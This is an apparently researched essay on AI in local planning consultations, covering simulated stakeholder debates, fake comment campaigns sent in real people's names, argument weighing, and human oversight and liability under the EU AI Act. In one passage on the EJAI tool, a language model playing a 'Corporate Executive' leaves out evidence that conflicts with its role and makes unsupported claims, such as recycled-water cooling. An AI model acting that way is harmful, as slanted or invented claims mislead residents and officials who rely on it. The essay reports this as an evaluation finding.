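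2. The stakeholders debate. Each proposal must separate its claim from the evidence and from the assumption that connects them. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and counts as conceded if nobody answers it. A Dung-style graph then determines which proposals survive.
3. The system assesses each proposal under several value systems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and reports where the stakeholders still disagree.

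If the model leaves out the residents of Station Road in the first step, the traffic there might never be mentioned. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that later steps can't recover a missing viewpoint. A proposal can also fail just because a model didn't write a reply.

KITA AI can rerun a past policy debate using only web pages from before the debate ended, to test whether it reproduces the outcome. It can also alter the scenario, in case the model's training data included the outcome. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these tests. Even a perfect record would show only that the system can predict what governments decide, which may not be what residents wanted. The researchers say nobody should treat its results as a consultation with the population.

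*EJAI* (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for disputes over data centers in the US that gives simulated stakeholders a smaller role. A resident picks a county on a map, sees environmental figures and local testimony, and asks questions. The answers cite their sources and list missing information, such as how much water a particular site would use. The resident can also have an "Environmental Advocate" and a "Corporate Executive" debate the same evidence. The tool's designers state that these two characters "do not represent, simulate, or speak for real stakeholders". After the debate, a table lists what the two share, how each interprets it and what neither can know. Unlike OmouAI, the tool does not calculate a verdict, and residents write their own recommendations.

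In a test with 21 questions, one automatic judge found support in the retrieved documents for 98% of EJAI's factual claims, and a stricter judge for 91%. Giving the model a side to argue made it less reliable. When it played the Corporate Executive on its own, it addressed only 85% of the points it should have covered, because it left out evidence that conflicted with the character's priorities. The Corporate Executive also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in the tests of the two characters, including the claim that data centers cool their equipment with recycled water. When the two characters debated each other, they covered 96% or 100% of the points, depending on who spoke first.

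Fifteen people then used EJAI, an ordinary chatbot and a map without AI to prepare for an imaginary town hall meeting. By the researchers' count, participants checked claims 21 times with EJAI, 12 times with the chatbot and 5 times with the map. But they drew on local knowledge only 47 times with EJAI, compared with more than 70 times with each of the others. The invented debate may have distracted them from what real residents had said. One participant called the characters stock figures, and another wanted to hear from an ordinary resident who knew little about data centers. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues also worry that a two-sided debate makes the company and the community look equally powerful.

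Software can also inform residents instead of standing in for them. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a plan, based on a real street in Lausanne, to replace some parking with bike lanes, benches and greenery. Everyone received the same facts, either as text and pictures or as a narrated 360-degree video. They then talked to two chatbots, "Flo", which answers factual questions, and "Gustavo", which asks about trade-offs, before voting themselves. People who had watched the video remembered more and were more likely to mention who would benefit. The participants were playing citizens of an imaginary city, so their votes are weak evidence of what Lausanne's residents want, but a council could test its leaflets and chatbots in this way before using them.

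### Comments in other people's names

In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area was due to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, when most items attract fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced them to CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises AI writing tools. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired the platform, did not say who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

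The large number of emails made the agency's staff suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and only five replied. Two had sent a comment, while three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

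It is also unclear whether AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign. The evidence of harm is that people disowned comments sent in their names, and such comments can be sent without a language model.

The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five and sent it back to a committee. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink credited the platform with changing the outcome. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge such rules in court. The vote was so close that any of these could have decided it.

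Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on the emails had not sent them. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that a company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. The regulator's staff recommended a year's delay, but Green doesn't establish how much the letters contributed.

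### Real people with longer letters

British public bodies describe a different problem, in which real people use AI to write more. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council faces a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a *Guardian* investigation in which an association of local government lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times as long, and that the longest it knew of had about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, 5% above the previous peak, though people may have written many of these without AI.

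Objector AI, a specialised service for planning objections, claims to analyse an application instantly and rank a user's possible objections by likely impact, according to Out-Law News' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. Planning experts criticise the service's lack of transparency.

An official can't treat these letters like the Californian emails, because each one may come from a real resident. Britain's information regulator warns that AI-written requests may contain invented information, and some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain. Staff still have to read them in case they contain a genuine grievance, and may need hours to reply to a letter that a resident can generate in minutes.

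### Checking who is speaking

The Los Angeles agency is considering a secure portal that would verify each commenter. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode or, in a consultation on bike lanes, whether the person cycles regularly. But software can answer these questions too. Stricter checks would stop more false names but would also deter people who worry about data leaks. Online commenting made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part, so a burdensome check could exclude the groups that simulated residents are supposed to represent.

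An agency can contact a random sample of senders instead of checking everyone, using phone or post to get more replies. If 100 people had replied in Los Angeles and 60 had disowned their comments, the agency could have estimated that between 50% and 70% of comments were unauthorised. It would have known that the total was meaningless, but not which comments to discard.

California has also changed its law with SB 1159, which provides that AI systems do not count as a "person" in public consultations and so allows agencies to ignore their comments. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, the bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, described a small town with 48 hours to find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments. That is less than six seconds per comment, even working around the clock.

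The act doesn't solve this problem, because the town would still have to work out which comments are automated. The town also couldn't safely discard every comment that looks machine-written. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that AI helps people with disabilities, and others who face barriers, write comments.

Disclosure rules have a similar weakness. A 2019 California law requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people politically, but a firm that is willing to use someone else's name won't label its messages as automated. Officials may also take residents less seriously if they admit to using AI. A more useful rule would require campaign platforms to state who paid them and to keep proof of each sender's consent.

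Agencies can also stop relying only on people who choose to write in. Sanchez calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since every voter is registered and votes once, but a yes-or-no vote can't set noise limits or negotiate benefits for a neighbourhood. For planning applications, longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* suggests structured questions and polls of a representative group of residents. A poll would show how many people put safety before trade, while the open consultation would still bring in arguments the organisers hadn't thought of.

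### Weighing arguments instead of counting submissions

An open consultation is easier to protect if officials group the submissions by argument and consider each argument once, instead of counting submissions. Then 20,000 emails about the cost of new heaters become a single point about cost. This also prevents copies from strengthening a claim the way they do in graphs with numerical scores.

Software can help sort consultation submissions. *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (University of Liverpool, 2025) describes a tool that researchers developed with planners in Greater Cambridge to read and summarise submissions, which range from a few sentences to more than 100 pages. The researchers point out that human readers also have biases and may give more weight to whatever they read last. The British housing ministry has piloted similar software with planning authorities,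 according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026).

Ignoring how many people make an argument discards evidence of how widespread a problem is, such as 300 residents independently reporting that parked cars block their wheelchairs or prams. Officials could keep this evidence by recording how many verified people made each argument. The software may also merge a rare point into a common one, as Bhatia and colleagues' Curator could.

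### Invented evidence

A false claim can do damage even if it appears in only one submission. Suppose a submission says that a survey found 900 extra cars a day on Station Road during the trial closure of Mill Lane, and no such survey exists. This is a distinct argument, so officials who weigh arguments will include it. In Dung's scheme, it is accepted until another argument attacks it, and it defeats the case for closing the lane. If the council disputes the survey but can't disprove it, Prakken's cautious rule and Nora's rule would still block the closure.

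Grouping submissions by argument can make fabricated submissions harder to notice. In Los Angeles, the clues included a shared email address and thanks addressed to the wrong official, and both disappear when software reduces the emails to a point about cost. A language model can also write a hundred different false claims as easily as a hundred copies of one, and staff would have to check each claim separately.

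The council could give factual claims no weight until someone supplies a source it can inspect, one that records who counted the cars, where and when. But a cited source may not support the claim. EJAI was built to cite its sources, yet they supported its claims only 89% of the time, or 84% according to the stricter judge. Requiring documents also disadvantages residents with first-hand knowledge. The shopkeeper on Mill Lane has no report to show that his only delivery comes at 8.30, so a council officer would have to go and look.

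Staff can't investigate every claim, so they should start with those that could change the decision. As in ARGORA, they can remove one claim at a time from the graph and see whether the recommendation changes. If removing the survey of Station Road changes the recommendation to closing the lane, then before the council votes, someone should phone the firm that supposedly carried out the survey.

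## Human oversight of traffic decisions under the EU AI Act

An official who phones the survey firm before a vote is checking work that software has sorted and summarised. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires human oversight, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Suppose Mill Lane is in an EU country and its council uses three tools. One controls the traffic lights at the end of the lane, one recommends a new road layout, and one summarises what residents have written.

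### Which tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. For roads, the system must be a "safety component" in the management and operation of traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that definition in July 2026. A safety component is now one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Systems that only improve efficiency or convenience don't qualify, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

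| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Controls signals | Yes | Whether the road authority is a "critical entity" |
| Recommends a layout | No | Whether preventing accidents makes it a safety component |
| Summarises arguments | No | Very little |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example that matches the first tool almost exactly, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. But the draft requires the road authority to be a critical entity, meaning that the national government has designated it under a separate law on essential services. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a capital and unregulated in a small town. The draft doesn't require authorities to reveal their status to suppliers, so residents may be unable to find out whether the rules apply.

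Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Signal cabinets normally contain a separate device that blocks conflicting green lights, and a vendor could cite it as a backup. But it would not prevent gridlock that delays an ambulance, which the draft also counts as a danger.

The layout tool is harder to classify. The draft excludes traffic analytics that do not "directly trigger changes in the traffic management". That seems to exclude SimTIO and Green Light, whose suggestions engineers enter by hand. Yet under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because only the engineer's involvement keeps Green Light from changing the signals directly.

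It is also unclear whether a tool meant to prevent accidents counts as a safety component. Nora's initiator asked how to make the school gates safer, which sounds much like the new definition's purpose of preventing risks to people, and the draft includes network planning among the road services it covers. But the draft requires a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and a recommendation to build a roundabout doesn't do that. Because of this doubt, a cautious vendor might advertise shorter queues instead of fewer injuries.

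Nora's agents might still fall under the Act even if they used hand-written rules. The European Union's amendment gives inspection bodies a list of AI technologies that includes both expert systems and agents.

### The exceptions for minor tasks

In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 6* lets a provider, the organization that supplies a system, claim an exception for some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparation for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider has to document the claim and register the system.

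The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders or detecting exact duplicates can qualify, but scoring documents or labelling some "less useful" does not. Looking up the relevant rules for an official counts as preparatory, but recommending what to do in a particular case goes beyond that. If the layout tool did count as a safety component, this exception would not cover it.

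Splitting the tool into several agents wouldn't help either, because the draft assesses linked agents that together influence a decision as a single system. Nora's mobility agent would be assessed as part of that system even if it only supplies scores to the initiator.

The summariser doesn't need an exception, because Annex III has no entry for public consultations. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or referendums, so a chatbot built to sway a local referendum on the lane would be covered. Most of the systems for argument and consultation described earlier therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a summary that drops the point about wheelchair users could change what the council builds.

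These readings could change because the Commission's May 2026 draft isn't binding and predates the new definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities.

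| Rule | Start date | In force now? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff in learning about AI (a softer duty since July 2026) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Classification, human oversight and the duties of users (Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 | No, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
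| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No |

The rule in the last row creates a loophole. If the council installs a signal controller in November 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the high-risk duties won't apply to it until August 2030.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amendment left other transparency duties in place. One of them, in Article 50, already affects the summariser. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A summary reviewed by a council officer could therefore go unlabelled even if it leaves out a minority's objection.

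### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
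- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Nobody can approve every change of a traffic light, so people overseeing a junction have to watch for patterns, such as pedestrians waiting longer each week. They also have to be able to return the lights to a fixed timing plan, since switching them off may not be a safe way to stop the system.

The organization using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under *Article 26* in the European Commission's edition. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, stop using it temporarily if the system appears to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. A council that supplies only data from vehicle detectors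 could have difficulty meeting this requirement, because the detectors may reveal little about pedestrians.

The Act is unclear about registration. Article 26 bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database, but Article 49 requires road-traffic systems to be registered nationally instead.

Two of the Act's protections for residents exclude infrastructure systems, including those for road traffic. *Article 27*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. *Article 86*, in the same edition, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Because of the exclusion, neither article protects residents affected by the signal controller,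 the only one of the three tools that is probably high-risk.

A resident can still complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. If the system helps make decisions "related to natural persons", the council may also have to tell people about it. It is unclear whether a signal plan that makes everyone at a crossing wait is such a decision.

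### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Under Article 14, providers must help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but no one has to show that this awareness prevents the bias. Experiments in other professions give reasons to doubt that it does.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Despite their training, these doctors scored 73% on average over all six cases, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice.

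Experience seems to help people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested category that they were told came from AI. When the suggestion was right, beginners chose the correct category 80% of the time and the most experienced group 82%. When it was wrong, beginners' accuracy fell to 20% and the most experienced group's to 46%.

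In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct unfair advice from software. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the software's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a less discouraging result. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would not reduce their deference.

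Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. This suggests that engineers should check the decisions they can judge better than the software. Manchester's engineers knew why some of their lights favoured buses, but they would have less to add to a simulation's estimate of how a queue spreads across forty junctions.

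None of these experiments involved traffic. Boston's engineers had approved the changes that the city later reversed, but we don't know how many bad suggestions they had already rejected, so we can't tell how well they catch errors. A council could measure this by planting suggestions it knows to be harmful. It would also have to count the good suggestions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every harmful one.

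Suppose 10 of every 100 suggestions are harmful, and engineers reject 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones. They accept 4 harmful suggestions and 72 good ones, so about 5% of the changes made on the street are harmful, compared with 10% without review. The review is worthwhile, but it also blocks 18 good changes.

### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring oversight can do harm. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some protect officials' discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, yet the policies make flawed systems look safe, so governments adopt software they might otherwise have rejected. Blame for errors can then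 shift from the agency and the vendor to the official who was supposed to catch them.

Green's objection applies only partly to the Act. Article 14 uses human oversight to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider also can't make a system low-risk just by adding a human reviewer. But the objection does apply to the disclosure rule for published text, where human review removes the duty to disclose, and to traffic analytics, which the draft excludes partly because the software doesn't change the signals itself. In both cases, a person's presence reduces scrutiny before anyone has checked whether that person catches mistakes.

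Some researchers reply that oversight can work if institutions design it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for overseers: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour and suitable intentions. An engineer with ten minutes to review fifty suggestions does not meet the condition on access to information. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes treating overseers as fallible too, with measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside review.

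Green's remedy is compatible with both replies. He wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve this case before the agency adopts the system. The disagreement is mainly about who must prove what. Under Green's proposal, a council would have to publish its test with planted errors before it connected the signal controller. The Act's closest equivalent is the assessment in Article 27. Road-traffic systems are exempt from it, but a council could still carry out both checks voluntarily.

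### What a record of arguments adds

An overseer who sees only a recommendation to close a lane can do little except trust it or start again. A record of the arguments shows which premises the recommendation depends on, so the overseer can focus on checking those. In Nora's dialogue, the obvious premise to check would be whether children would use the bridges. The experiment on confirmation bias described earlier showed that a record doesn't guarantee better judgement. It helps only if the overseer can then obtain independent evidence, for example by visiting the street.

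An auditor needs to compare many decisions. The logs that Article 26 covers may record when a system acted, but the Act doesn't require them to include people's objections or the reasons for rejecting them. With those objections and reasons, an auditor could check how often reviewers overrode the software, which objections they dismissed, and whether the objectors turned out to be right. Keeping logs for six months wouldn't be long enough for this. Milton's trial, for example, had been running for over a year when MassDOT's crash figures became available. A council should keep the record at least until it has evaluated the change and the time for appeals has passed.

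The record lets a resident who appeals make a specific complaint instead of a general one. The shopkeeper could show that nobody answered his point about the 8.30 delivery, or that a summary had merged it with complaints about parking. Since Article 86 doesn't cover road traffic, he would have to obtain the record under national law on public decisions or access to documents. He should also check when each argument was added, because a language model can write convincing reasons after the decision that don't show how the council made it.

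### Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose a program proposes a shorter green phase for pedestrians. An engineer approves it after a quick look, the council adopts it, and a car hits a child who is still crossing. The software can't be punished or pay compensation, and the engineer is the easiest person to blame because they approved the change. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

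The Act's division of duties suggests a fairer way to allocate responsibility. The provider is responsible for a design that hides the pedestrian's waiting and crossing times from the reviewer. The council is responsible for giving the engineer too little time, training or authority, and for continuing to use the system after warnings. The engineer is responsible for ignoring visible information that a competent person would have acted on. Residents who argued honestly for faster traffic did not make the decision and should not share legal responsibility for it.

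Breaching the Act can lead to a fine, but whether the child's family receives compensation depends on national law and on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and can make a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect even if nobody was negligent. However, a council's choice to put traffic flow ahead of crossing time is not a product defect, and the council is responsible for it under national law.

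The record of arguments can help separate these cases. If the software reported a crossing time of nine seconds when the true figure was six, the fault lies in the tool or its data. If it reported six and a parent objected that small children need nine, the council knew of the risk and accepted it. A council shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by saying the group decided together, so the record should name the official or committee that had the power to refuse.
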